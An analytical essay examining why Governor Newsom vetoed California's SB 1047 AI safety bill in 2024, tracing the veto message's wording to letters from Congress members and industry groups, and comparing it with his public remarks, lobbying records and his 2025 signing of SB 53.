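Newsom openly disagreed with some of the critics about federal authority. Ball argued in August that if the bill's new board needed experts in nuclear and biological weapons, its work obviously belonged to the federal government. He also feared that companies would have to give California classified results from tests they had run with federal agencies. On Labenz's podcast, he compared the state agency that would have written the rules to a back office for human resources and IT. He expected states such as Texas to resent being governed from Sacramento, because the bill would have applied to any company that distributed a covered model in California.

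The bill's final text partly addressed this objection. It would not have applied where federal law pre-empted it or where it conflicted with a federal contract, and it required the state's guidance to be consistent with the US AI Safety Institute's. These provisions would not have satisfied anyone who thought California should stay out of the matter.

Newsom thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted" and rejected the view that the state had no role in addressing AI's national security implications. The day after the veto, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that Newsom intended California to be America's main AI regulator if need be. Chau had quoted Lofgren's view in August that work on catastrophic risks belonged at the federal level. He later listed Newsom's California-only sentence among his "key quotes" on the veto without mentioning that Newsom disagreed with her.

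Ball preferred federal laws, but he said on the Lawfare podcast that parts of SB 1047 might work as separate state or federal laws. Newsom argued against the view that California should leave catastrophic risks to Washington.

### What Newsom's silence shows

A governor doesn't have to give every reason for a veto and may leave out the most important one. Mowshowitz suspected that Newsom had done this, and Rozenshtein doubted that rereading the message would ever explain the decision. Newsom's earlier remark about a chilling effect makes it hard to believe that he had never considered the burden on developers.

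Newsom could have included the open-weight objection in a single sentence. It was specific and applied to the final text, and some of the bill's supporters accepted part of it. He may have left it out because he disagreed, because he did not want to seem to be protecting Meta, or because it did not fit well with his warning about small models. Nobody can tell from the message which explanation is right, so its text does not establish that he adopted the objection. The successor law he signed in 2025 dropped the liability provisions, but his reasons for signing it may have differed from his reasons for vetoing SB 1047.

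## Wording the message shares with letters from Congress and industry

In August and September 2024, members of Congress, trade groups and researchers wrote to California officials opposing SB 1047, and some of their wording reappears in the veto message. In the longest match, Newsom wrote that the US AI Safety Institute was developing guidance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Representative Zoe Lofgren had used the same eight words on 7 August in a letter to Wiener, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) posted on their website. She wrote that she supported AI governance for that purpose but thought SB 1047 would fall short of it.

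### Eight words in a row

Newsom seems to have borrowed the word "demonstrable" from Lofgren, who used it three times in three pages. He used it once in his message, and elsewhere wrote of "real" and "actual" threats and of "specific, known risks".

The phrase could have reached Newsom's office in several ways. Lofgren sent her letter to Wiener, not to the governor, but two days later the California Chamber of Commerce repeated the phrase in a news alert about the letter (CalChamber, 2024). On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House wrote to Newsom. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quotes them on "demonstrable AI risks", and if they also repeated the full phrase, Newsom received it directly. He could also have heard it from Lofgren, since the two sat together at the Democratic convention a few days later.

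A shared phrase is stronger evidence that one writer had read the other when it was less likely to be written independently. Suppose one in a hundred people who had read Lofgren's letter would reuse her eight words, and one in a million who hadn't would write them by chance. Finding those words then makes the odds that the writer had read the letter 10,000 times higher. But if one in five opponents of any bill call it "well-intentioned", whether or not they have read each other's letters, finding that word doesn't change the odds.

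This calculation would not hold if both offices had read an older document containing the phrase, because the chance of someone using it without having Lofgren's letter would then be higher than one in a million. Such a document could well exist, since Newsom attached the phrase to a federal institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Lofgren had helped to write the law behind NIST's work on AI risk. Her letter is the earliest document found with the phrase, but she may not have coined it.

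Even if someone in Newsom's office consulted the letter while writing the message, that would not show why he vetoed the bill. A governor can decide first and have staff look for suitable language afterwards. People also borrow phrases from arguments they reject, and Newsom did something like that here.

Lofgren used "demonstrable risks" to mean harms such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. She contrasted these with mass casualties and weapons, for which she saw little scientific evidence. Newsom applied her phrase to federal guidance on national security risks, which normally include those weapons.

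Newsom and Lofgren also disagreed about whether California should regulate such risks at all. On 19 August she and Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly, with a copy to Newsom. They recalled defending California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal pre-emption, but argued that the state should defer to the federal government on this subject (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024).

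Lofgren's letter of 7 August also had a long paragraph on open-source models. She predicted that developers would stop releasing such models if the law held them liable for other people's misuse, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system its developer could switch off. She also cited a federal report from July that recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them for now. If the governor's staff did borrow from the letter, they had seen these objections, so Newsom's silence on open-weight models was probably deliberate.

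### Whether the risks were hypothetical

Lofgren accused Wiener of concentrating on "hypothetical existential risks" while ignoring harms that AI was already causing. Wiener replied on 11 August that the bill was about dangers such as a cyberattack that shut down the electric grid or the banks, or a model that helped someone create a new pathogen, not about extinction. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named help with weapons as a potential threat from their models, and that NIST recommended testing for it.

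Wiener was right to object to the word "existential", since a disaster could meet the bill's definition of critical harm and still fall far short of extinction. The word "hypothetical" is harder to dismiss, because in August 2024 nobody had used an AI model to cause mass casualties, and a developer's warning about what its next model might do is a forecast. Wiener's best evidence was specialists' opinion that the models were improving fast. But Lofgren's standard would rule out any law against a new kind of disaster until the first one had happened, and Newsom wrote that the state should not wait for that.

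Wiener had a better answer to her complaint that the bill ignored existing harms. He explained that Congress often puts everything on a subject into one large bill, while California's legislature takes up separate bills. He listed nine other bills then before the legislature, on subjects including deepfakes, election advertising, discrimination by automated systems and labels for AI-generated content. He added that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 were also opposing those bills.

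Newsom's own message supports Wiener on this. He praised the legislature for sending him bills on misinformation, deepfakes and disruption to the workforce, three of the five harms on Lofgren's list. He could have named these harms from the bills themselves, so the overlap doesn't show that he borrowed from her letter. Tony Samp of the law firm DLA Piper told Roll Call that Newsom had signed 17 AI-related laws. Newsom did not criticize SB 1047 for omitting deepfakes, which would have been hard to justify after signing those laws.

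Lofgren and Wiener also disagreed about whether the science was ready. She wrote that the bill relied on NIST guidance that "does not yet exist". He replied that NIST had just published a detailed draft, and that a legislature that waited for finished standards would never pass anything. Both descriptions were accurate, because the guidance existed only as a draft. Lofgren took this as a sign that the bill was premature, while Newsom cited NIST's unfinished guidance as a good example of evidence-based work.

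Newsom's third objection, that the bill lacked an empirical basis, is close to Lofgren's. On 7 August she complained of requirements "without a sound evidentiary basis", and she and Eshoo repeated the point twelve days later. But Lofgren wanted legislators to put the bill aside for further study, while Newsom wrote that safety protocols had to be adopted.

Newsom ignored Lofgren and Eshoo's alternative of federal rules on the physical tools people need to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor had likewise wanted defences at the point of attack. Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that California could not keep out a dangerous open model, because someone in another state could publish it online. This is a fair criticism of a state law, but it is weaker than it sounds because the bill was not limited to Californian companies.

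On the day of the veto, Lofgren praised Newsom in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024). She said any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data", as she had written in her letters. Her letters of 7 and 19 August make this demand but do not use the word "empirical", so she may have been echoing Newsom.

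### Phrases that were everywhere

Newsom called AI "a technology still in its infancy". Lofgren had written that the science of AI safety was still in its infancy, and the eight House members wrote the same of methods for understanding and reducing AI's risks. On 30 August, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association together asked for a veto and described the science of measuring AI as in its infancy (SIIA, 2024).

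Newsom's sentence resembles the wording of the letters but makes a different argument. The letter writers argued that a law requiring tests for a model's dangerous abilities is premature because nobody yet knows how to do such tests. Newsom used the sentence to introduce his point that regulation must be adaptable: because the technology itself is young, a legislature can act now as long as it can change the rules later.

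The shared word "well-intentioned" is even weaker evidence of borrowing, because opponents of a colleague's bill nearly always praise its intentions before criticizing it. Newsom applied the word to the bill, as SIIA and CalChamber had. KQED quotes an August open letter in which Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Lofgren wrote of Wiener's "good intentions", and Fei-Fei Li used "well-meaning".

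The term "bad actors" matters more because it is unclear whom Newsom meant when he called for severe consequences for them. CalChamber, SIIA and the signatories of a joint letter from NetChoice, a technology trade group, all used it for people who misuse a model, not the company that built it. If Newsom took the term from them, he meant that the law should punish criminals and leave careful developers alone. But the term is too common to trace to any particular source.

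The SIIA letter and the veto message both use "trajectory" and "adaptability", but in different senses, so these matches are not evidence that Newsom adopted SIIA's arguments. SIIA meant the trajectory of future legal protections and AI models that customers can adapt, while Newsom meant the trajectory of AI's abilities and a law that can change.

Newsom wrote in his veto message that California had 32 of the 50 leading AI companies. CalChamber had put the figure at 35, with 21 of them in San Francisco, when it requested a veto three weeks earlier. Whoever drafted the message evidently got the number from another source or corrected CalChamber's.

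### Newsom's objections in the veto requests

The closest match to Newsom's argument about small models is a veto request that CalChamber (2024) and 13 other organizations, including the National Venture Capital Association and TechNet, sent him on 6 September. They objected that the bill defined covered models by computing power and cost rather than capability. They wrote that the bill, "by equating model size to risk", was both too broad and too narrow, because developers could keep building cheaper and more efficient models capable of critical harm "unchecked".

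In a letter to Newsom while he was deciding on the bill, CalChamber treated the gap in coverage as a danger to the public, which none of the newsletter critics had done. Newsom also contrasted size with risk much as CalChamber had.

CalChamber's letter resembles Newsom's message only in part. CalChamber was worried about efficient models, while Newsom wrote of "smaller, specialized" ones, which need not be especially efficient. The letter also covers the point in just two sentences, as the third example under a heading about vagueness. Much of the rest is about how many businesses the bill would hurt, and one heading reads that the bill "is not limited to large developers". The groups were using every argument they had, and they did not ask for rules on small models. They suggested an executive order or a new bill the next year, perhaps based on the US AI Safety Institute's standards.

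Lofgren and Eshoo also saw a problem in a law that bound only a few major companies, but their concern was that those companies would gain influence over the regulators and use it to protect themselves. They advised legislators to find ways for small firms to meet the same requirements as large ones, which would presumably have meant covering more companies. Their worry about who writes the rules is reasonable, but it is unrelated to how dangerous a small model is.

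Newsom's phrase "false sense of security" does not appear in either of Lofgren's letters, in CalChamber's request for a veto or in the letters from SIIA and NetChoice. Several of these writers doubted the bill would make anyone safer, and SIIA thought it would drive users to less safe foreign models. But none of them made Newsom's argument that the public would wrongly believe itself protected.

The argument about uses was much more common. NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups told Newsom that the bill's "fundamental problem" was that it regulated model development instead of misuse. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) dates their letter to 27 August. CalChamber also objected to regulating the technology itself instead of its "implementation and uses".

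Newsom shared the groups' complaint about the bill, but not their remedy or their view of the danger. NetChoice wanted to punish people who misuse AI, which would require a court case after the misuse. Newsom seemed to want rules based on how AI is used, which would bind hospitals and banks in advance. NetChoice also called the harms that the bill addressed "entirely theoretical", while Newsom disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve.

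A few individuals came closer to Newsom's wording. The *Open Letter* asking him to veto the bill had 228 signatures by mid-September, and many signatories added messages to him. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor, wrote "Regulate use cases." Nick Schifano, who runs a startup, preferred rules "targeting specific deployment circumstances". Newsom made nearly the same point as Schifano when he complained that the bill ignored whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments". The *Open Letter* itself asks only that regulation be "grounded in evidence", make AI safer in practice and promote innovation.

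Li, whom Newsom recruited to help with the analysis he wanted, wrote in a Fortune commentary on 6 August that the bill would punish developers, damage open-source work and cripple academic research (Li, 2024). She called the threshold arbitrary, but her concern was that universities would one day exceed it if they got more money for computing, so she wanted the law to cover fewer models, not more.

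Li's argument closest to Newsom's message was her complaint that the bill did nothing about bias and deepfakes. Her other main published arguments are missing from the message, even if he relied on her advice for the veto.

The same is true of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), which called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work and threaten the open-source models that small businesses use. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, warned that the bill would leave startups more dependent on proprietary systems. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Senator Wiener remarked that OpenAI's letter did not criticize a single provision of the bill. Wiener was not a neutral reader, but if he was right, the letter is an unlikely source for a complaint about thresholds.

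Most of these letters and statements warn about open-source AI, but the veto message omits that warning. It does include the small-model argument, which CalChamber made near the end of its letter. So Newsom's staff did not simply collect the opponents' most frequent complaints.

| Wording or argument in the message | Earliest document found | Did a newsletter critic have it first? |
|---|---|---|
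| "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety" | Lofgren to Wiener, 7 August | None found |
| "still in its infancy" | Lofgren to Wiener, 7 August, about safety science | None found |
| "well-intentioned" | Pelosi's open letter, August, quoted by KQED | Howard called the intent commendable in April |
| "false sense of security" | None before the message | None found |
| Cheaper models may be as dangerous as large ones | CalChamber coalition, 6 September | Only in part: Howard wrote in June that harm is not tied to size |
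| The law should look at uses | Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, 12 March | Yes |
| The law needs a basis in evidence | Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on extinction estimates, 26 July | Yes |

In this comparison, newsletter writers were early to make the two broad arguments, about uses and evidence. The most easily traced wording came from Congress, and business lobbyists made the fullest version of the small-model argument.

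### Links back to the newsletter writers

The newsletter critics' work could have reached the governor through some of the letters, most directly through Lofgren's. When she told Wiener that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, she cited in a footnote the paper on open models that Kapoor led and Narayanan co-wrote. The footnote comes one page after the eight words Newsom later used. If his staff had her letter, they had a reference to research on that evidence by two of the newsletter critics. However, it was an academic paper with many authors, and nothing in the message suggests that anyone in Sacramento looked it up.

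SIIA's letter to Newsom quoted "one commentator" as saying that the bill was like an industry-wide consent order, a settlement in which a company accused of wrongdoing accepts supervision. The letter linked to the source, a Substack newsletter called Out of Control, but did not name it. Newsom did not use the comparison.

The lobbying group Chamber of Progress quotes Ball's Orange County Register article in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. In the article, Ball retold his story of the phishing email to a wastewater plant. He compared investigating the developer for perjury with prosecuting Ford because bank robbers had driven a Mustang. The Chamber of Progress page also quotes Howard on the risk to California's leadership in AI. By signing the NetChoice letter, Chamber of Progress later told Newsom to regulate misuse instead of models. But that letter mentions neither Ball nor his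 example, and by then Wiener had removed the perjury penalty.

Chau signed the *Open Letter* as executive director of Alliance for the Future and added a request that Newsom protect the open research, development and distribution of advanced software. This is the clearest case of a newsletter critic addressing Newsom directly, but the veto message omits Chau's open-source objection.

Otherwise, the opponents mostly cited one another. NetChoice quoted the eight House members, SIIA linked to their letter, the U.S. Chamber referred to Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna, and CalChamber quoted Pelosi. CalChamber's letter to Newsom also quoted his own remarks from a symposium at Berkeley earlier that year. Newsom could therefore have received the same argument from several opponents, none of whom originated it.

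The dates on the letters cannot show where the shared arguments originated. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a San Francisco Chronicle report on the letter of 15 August, said that the House members' arguments seemed to echo those of Meta and of venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen. If so, some of what Newsom appears to share with Congress may have come from the industry, in conversations before anyone sent a letter.

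## Newsom's public remarks and reports of lobbying before the veto

Newsom discussed SB 1047 publicly on 17 September 2024, eight days after it reached his desk and twelve days before he vetoed it. He was speaking on stage with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, at Dreamforce, the software company's conference in San Francisco. Some of the doubts he expressed there were closer to the newsletter critics' arguments than the reasons in his veto message were.

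### What Newsom said at Dreamforce

According to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024), Newsom said he wanted regulation that supported risk-taking "but not recklessness". He found this hard to achieve with SB 1047 because of its "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community".

Howard, Lambert, Lee and Ng had all warned that the bill would discourage companies from publishing their models. Newsom evidently had a similar worry in mid-September, though he left it out of the veto message. None of the news reports quotes him explaining how the bill would cause this harm, so he may have accepted the critics' argument about liability for other people's copies of a model, or only their conclusion.

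Newsom could also have got the idea somewhere other than a newsletter. The *Open Letter* asking him to veto the bill was still collecting signatures the day before he spoke. It warned that the bill would stifle open-source AI and have a "chilling effect" on investment. Lawyers and lobbyists use that phrase about all kinds of laws, so Newsom's use of it is weak evidence that he had read the letter. But the letter shows that people were making the open-source argument to him directly.

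Newsom also raised competition, saying that California dominated AI and that he didn't want to lose that lead. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reports that he called some of the other AI bills awaiting his signature "more surgical" and that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. "I can't solve for everything," he said, according to TechCrunch. "What can we solve for?" Lofgren had used the words "demonstrable" and "hypothetical" in her August letter to Wiener.

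Newsom was not wholly against the bill. He suggested that people had probably exaggerated how much it would disrupt the industry overnight, and said he was more worried about the effect of signing the wrong bills over several years. He also felt responsible for addressing "some of the more extreme concerns" about AI, which he said even its biggest promoters shared. He did not say whether he would sign the bill. TechCrunch's reporter thought he might have been tailoring his remarks to a technology industry audience.

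Bettors on Polymarket, a prediction market, took the remarks as a bad sign for the bill, and its estimated chance of becoming law fell from 46 to 20 per cent that day, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. The share prices of the big AI companies did not move noticeably then or after the veto, and Mowshowitz concluded that the bill could not have been a serious threat to the industry.

The share prices count against predictions of disaster, but they can't rule out a smaller chilling effect. If the bill would have reduced the value of the chipmaker Nvidia by 1 per cent, Nvidia's shares should have risen by about a quarter of 1 per cent when the bill's chance of becoming law fell by 26 percentage points. That is too little to notice on an ordinary trading day. Nvidia's share price also wouldn't reveal much about harm to a university laboratory or a small company that builds on free models.

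### What changed in twelve days

| Subject | Dreamforce, 17 September | Veto message, 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source AI | Main example of the "chilling effect" | Not mentioned |
| Competitiveness | California dominates AI and could lose its lead | California has 32 of the 50 leading companies, and the bill might curtail innovation |
| Kinds of risk | Contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones | Praised work on "demonstrable risks" and bills on known ones |
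| How people use AI | Called some other bills "more surgical" | Objected that the bill ignored uses |
| Small models | No reported remark | Objected that the bill left them out |
| Study of where AI is heading | No reported remark | Objected that the bill lacked one |
| Catastrophes | Felt responsible for addressing extreme concerns | Agreed that the state could not wait for one |

Newsom repeated his concern for competitiveness in the veto message, but more mildly, writing of "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology" instead of losing California's dominance. He also repeated his preference for dealing with demonstrable risks but stopped contrasting them with hypothetical ones, which would have been awkward in a letter where he called for action before a catastrophe.

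His objection about uses loosely resembled his earlier use of the word "surgical", since the bills he was signing dealt with particular problems such as election deepfakes. His demand for a trajectory analysis and his complaint about small models were both new, at least in public, and the complaint about small models is the hardest to connect with what he had said on stage.

Mowshowitz thought this complaint contradicted the warning about a chilling effect. But Newsom's reported words were about open source, and the most important publisher of large open models was Meta. Someone could consistently want Meta to keep publishing its models and also want rules for a small model that is good at designing pathogens. Newsom never explained, however, how the state could regulate small models without discouraging their developers, many of whom also publish their work.

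### Who tried to influence the decision

The fullest account of the opposition is Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). The opponents it names include Meta, OpenAI and three investors: Marc Andreessen of a16z; Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator; and Ron Conway, who had supported both Newsom and Wiener. Opponents hired prominent lobbying firms, some run by people with ties to Newsom. Ng is the only newsletter critic mentioned in the article, which reports that he turned up unannounced at a Y Combinator event in July to attack the bill in front of Wiener.

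Much of this campaign targeted legislators and the public, but some opponents appealed directly to the governor. The National Venture Capital Association, a trade group, asked him on 12 September to veto the bill, six days after joining CalChamber's request for a veto (NVCA 2024). Members of Congress also wrote to him. Some of the pressure may have had little to do with AI. Politico reports that many people saw Pelosi's intervention as an attempt to weaken Wiener, who wanted the House seat that her daughter might also seek.

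Nonprofits and startup founders also opposed the bill. The president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that the bill's wording would probably have shut out people building on open source, including academics and nonprofits like his own. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes a letter from Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders, who thought vague language in the bill could "kill California tech".

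Supporters of the bill also lobbied Newsom. More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures wrote to ask him to sign it, saying they hoped he would stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. Bengio, Hinton and Elon Musk endorsed the bill. Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, released an AI-generated rock song urging a veto.

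More than 150 organizations and individuals publicly opposed the bill, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. That count exaggerates the breadth of the opposition because trade groups with overlapping members are counted separately. In a poll that Ball had helped to word neutrally, 62 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it, though few voters had thought much about it.

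Wiener told KQED, in *California Blinks*, that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was going through the legislature. Wiener had met a16z, the large technology companies and several of the Stanford professors who opposed the bill, and had changed it in response to constructive criticism. Wiener was disappointed by the veto and has reason to blame the governor's office for not talking, and Newsom may have preferred to wait until the bill reached his desk. But if Wiener is right, Newsom never asked him to cover small models.

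### What the lobbying records show

California's disclosure rules make it impossible to tell how much anyone spent on SB 1047. Organizations that employ lobbyists must report their total lobbying spending each quarter, but not the amount spent on each bill (CalMatters, 2024). They spent a record of nearly $168 million from July to September 2024 on issues including AI and petrol prices.

Google reported about $10.7 million of that, more than anyone else, but most of it was not spent on SB 1047. According to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials*, Google gave $7 million to one trade group and $2.75 million to another, and both used the money almost entirely for advertising against two bills that would have made technology companies pay for journalism. That left roughly $950,000 for all of Google's other lobbying, on more than 30 bills.

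Google's filing lists the governor's office among those it lobbied but doesn't show which bills they discussed. Wiener said that Google's work against SB 1047 was "not a tidal wave of activity" and took place mostly online. Meta spent nearly $366,000 on lobbying in the same quarter, also on several subjects. These sums are small for companies of their size, but neither the sums nor the filings would reflect informal contact, such as a phone call from an old friend of the governor.

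Newsom had many friends in the technology industry. Benioff is the godfather of his oldest child, and the founders of Google were guests at his wedding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway, each gave over $100,000 to help him fight a recall attempt.

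Two accounts by supporters of the bill report that a16z hired someone close to Newsom. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* states that the firm hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist, and that Conway "reportedly lobbied hard" against the bill. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, published before the veto, also describes a16z hiring one of Newsom's closest advisers. Kinney's position was already controversial in 2020, when the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom's friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* reported that he advised Newsom while companies paid his firm to influence the administration.

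Hiring Kinney would have given a16z a good route to the governor, but neither account describes Kinney and Newsom discussing SB 1047. The evidence about Conway is similarly incomplete. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, puts him at the top of its list of people to whom Newsom plausibly owed favours. This is inferred from Conway's donations, and the author admits he does not fully understand why Conway opposed the bill. A year later, Capitol Weekly described Conway as someone Newsom listened to on "all things tech", but did not know what effect he had on particular bills.

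The post also counts Reid Hoffman, another wealthy investor, as an influential opponent. Politico reports only that Hoffman praised Newsom's leadership after the veto, which doesn't show that Hoffman had asked for it.

### Whether Newsom meant what he wrote

Few people who followed the bill closely were surprised by the veto, but MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* described the reason as surprising. Piper asked whether anyone in California believed Newsom had rejected the bill for not being comprehensive enough. She thought he had given in to lobbyists and would have vetoed a broader bill too. Cohen pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill didn't go far enough.

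Mowshowitz agreed with them on thezvi. He thought Newsom had vetoed the bill out of concern for the industry, in response to lobbying, or to help his chances of becoming president, and had then looked for a reason that sounded better. He allowed that Newsom might sincerely have believed the bill would do harm, but he did not accept that Newsom had wanted a stricter one.

Pelosi praised the veto on grounds that conflicted with Newsom's letter. In a post, she thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech" to dominate AI. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, noted that the letter had criticized the bill for exempting small models, an exemption meant to spare small companies. He remarked that California's Democrats were not trying very hard to show that any principle was involved. Pelosi's misreading of the letter doesn't show that Newsom was insincere when he signed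 it.

Newsom's claim about small models is also more plausible than his critics suggested. CalChamber had told him three weeks earlier that the bill would leave cheap but dangerous models unchecked. In mid-September OpenAI released its o1 models, which spend longer working on a question before they answer. In the podcast by Rozenshtein and colleagues, Ball said that these were the most capable models then available by benchmark scores, but that their training did not appear to have needed enough compute for SB 1047 to cover them. He found the veto message confusing and contradictory, but thought Newsom was right that choosing a threshold was hard.

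So Newsom could sincerely have believed that a model's size was becoming a poor guide to its danger. It is harder to believe that this was why he vetoed the bill, because none of his reported remarks before 29 September suggests that he wanted a law on small models.

One of Astral Codex Ten's sources read Newsom more generously, as asking the state to regulate applications rather than the underlying models. This would explain his objection to size-based rules, because a small model can power a risky application. It fits his sentence about small models less well, since he wrote that the models themselves might become dangerous.

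Ball took a different part of the message at face value. He believed Newsom's promise of more regulation, so he devoted much of his post about the veto to warning about use-based rules. But he guessed that Newsom had issued the veto during a San Francisco 49ers game so that fewer people would notice. When Samuel Hammond asked why he was so cynical, Ball replied that a politician's tactics are different from the strategy of people like themselves. Hammond then teased him for calling other people cynical while offering a theory like this one.

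Ball's view is consistent, since a governor can sincerely plan to regulate AI and still prefer to announce an unpopular veto on a Sunday afternoon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also welcomed Newsom's apparent agreement that many people would have to work together to find the right rules for AI, though Mowshowitz attributed this to diplomacy.

### Persuasion, lobbying, ambition or caution

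Press reports and Newsom's public remarks can make some explanations for the veto more likely than others, but they cannot settle why he vetoed the bill. They help only where the explanations predict different things. The veto itself doesn't favor any of the explanations, because they all predict it.

Newsom was already making the critics' arguments at Dreamforce, before he decided on the bill, as would be expected if they had persuaded him. He had also been listening to both sides, and described standing backstage at an AI conference while two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign. But if the open-source argument had convinced him, he would have had good reason to repeat it in the veto message, and he did not.

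Newsom could also have sought amendments to the bill. He did so with a bill requiring human operators in driverless trucks, which he vetoed the same weekend. According to the Los Angeles Times, he wrote in his veto message for that bill that he had offered several amendments but they were not accepted. By Wiener's account, there was no such negotiation over SB 1047. This makes it less likely that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly for its narrow scope, because an amendment could have widened it. It is weaker evidence against the objection about uses being his main reason, since no small amendment would turn a law about models into one about hospitals and banks.

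Lobbying would explain why Newsom sided with an industry that wanted a veto, and his vetoes of the truck bills fit the same pattern. But obedience to the industry alone doesn't explain his record. In 2024 he signed a law restricting addictive feeds for children over the objections of Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, and in 2022 he signed a children's privacy law that NetChoice then challenged in court. He may have treated AI differently because so much new money depended on it.

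Newsom's signing of SB 53 the following year also doesn't show whether lobbying or persuasion led to the veto. Major AI labs did not publicly oppose SB 53, according to Politico's *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025). He may have signed it because the pressure had eased, or because the bill was narrower and he objected to less of it. The two explanations also overlap, since lobbyists make arguments too. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that on a bill like SB 1047 the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive that person was. He may have been joking, but the remark suggests that access mattered and that he had not settled on a reason of his own.

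Presidential ambition is the least useful explanation for Newsom's veto, because it could have led him either way. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors would be frightening for anyone considering a run for president. But the bill was popular with voters of both parties, and Hollywood, which also gives generously to Democrats, wanted him to sign it. Kamala Harris was the Democratic candidate that autumn, so KQED presumed Newsom's plans were on hold. Ambition would explain the veto only if he expected donors to remember the bill longer than voters would.

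Caution fits more of the evidence, since it would account for Newsom's late decision, his worry about the cumulative effect of wrong bills and his request for more study. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, told KQED that many people in Sacramento could not judge the bill's technical effects and might have decided that a veto was safer after hearing many companies call the bill dangerous. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, described Newsom to Politico as "actually quite risk-averse" and noted that the state's income tax depends heavily on the technology industry.

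Caution doesn't explain why Newsom feared signing the bill more than vetoing it. A governor worried about a catastrophe could have been cautious by signing, particularly if he thought, as he said at Dreamforce, that people had overstated the immediate disruption. The loss he described most vividly there was California's lead in AI. He publicly expressed specific concern for the industry before the veto, but raised his concern about unregulated small models only in the veto letter.

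## What Newsom accepted in 2025, when he signed SB 53

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Wiener had also written. His decision to sign it helps test the reasons in his veto message, because a fault that both bills share can't have been enough on its own to make him veto SB 1047. The test is only rough, since the bills differ in many ways and much else had changed in the year between them.

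### The report Newsom had asked for

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that three people would help the state find a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court and then president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their task, as quoted in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, was an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 sets of comments and released the final version on 17 June.

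*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) mostly gathered findings from elsewhere. It relied heavily on an international scientific report led by Bengio. Contributors to that report disagreed about whether AI's abilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. The California report did say that the computing power used to train leading models was increasing about fourfold a year, and the amount of training data about two-and-a-half-fold. Newsom therefore received a good summary of the evidence and of the experts' disagreements, but not much of a forecast.

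The evidence had grown since the veto. In February 2025 OpenAI reported "Medium" risk for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and autonomy. In May Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google thought a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might, within months, significantly help people carry out serious cyberattacks. Bommasani and colleagues took most of this from documents the companies had published voluntarily. SB 1047 would have required such documents, so part of the evidence Newsom wanted came from disclosures that his veto had left optional.

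Newsom's veto message had left it unclear whether lawmakers could act on predicted risks or only on demonstrated ones. Bommasani and colleagues argued that they could act on predictions, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous harm. For dangers such as AI-enabled biological attacks, where they found the evidence growing but inconclusive, they recommended "evidence-generating" policies to uncover more. They cited Casper and colleagues, who had made the same argument in a paper critical of Newsom's message.

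The working group partly agreed with Newsom about thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues considered four kinds, based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of training, the model's test results, or its effect on the world (such as its number of users). The last two are hard to use for rules about training. For example, if a developer learns only after release that a law on choosing training data covers its model, it is too late to comply when choosing that data.

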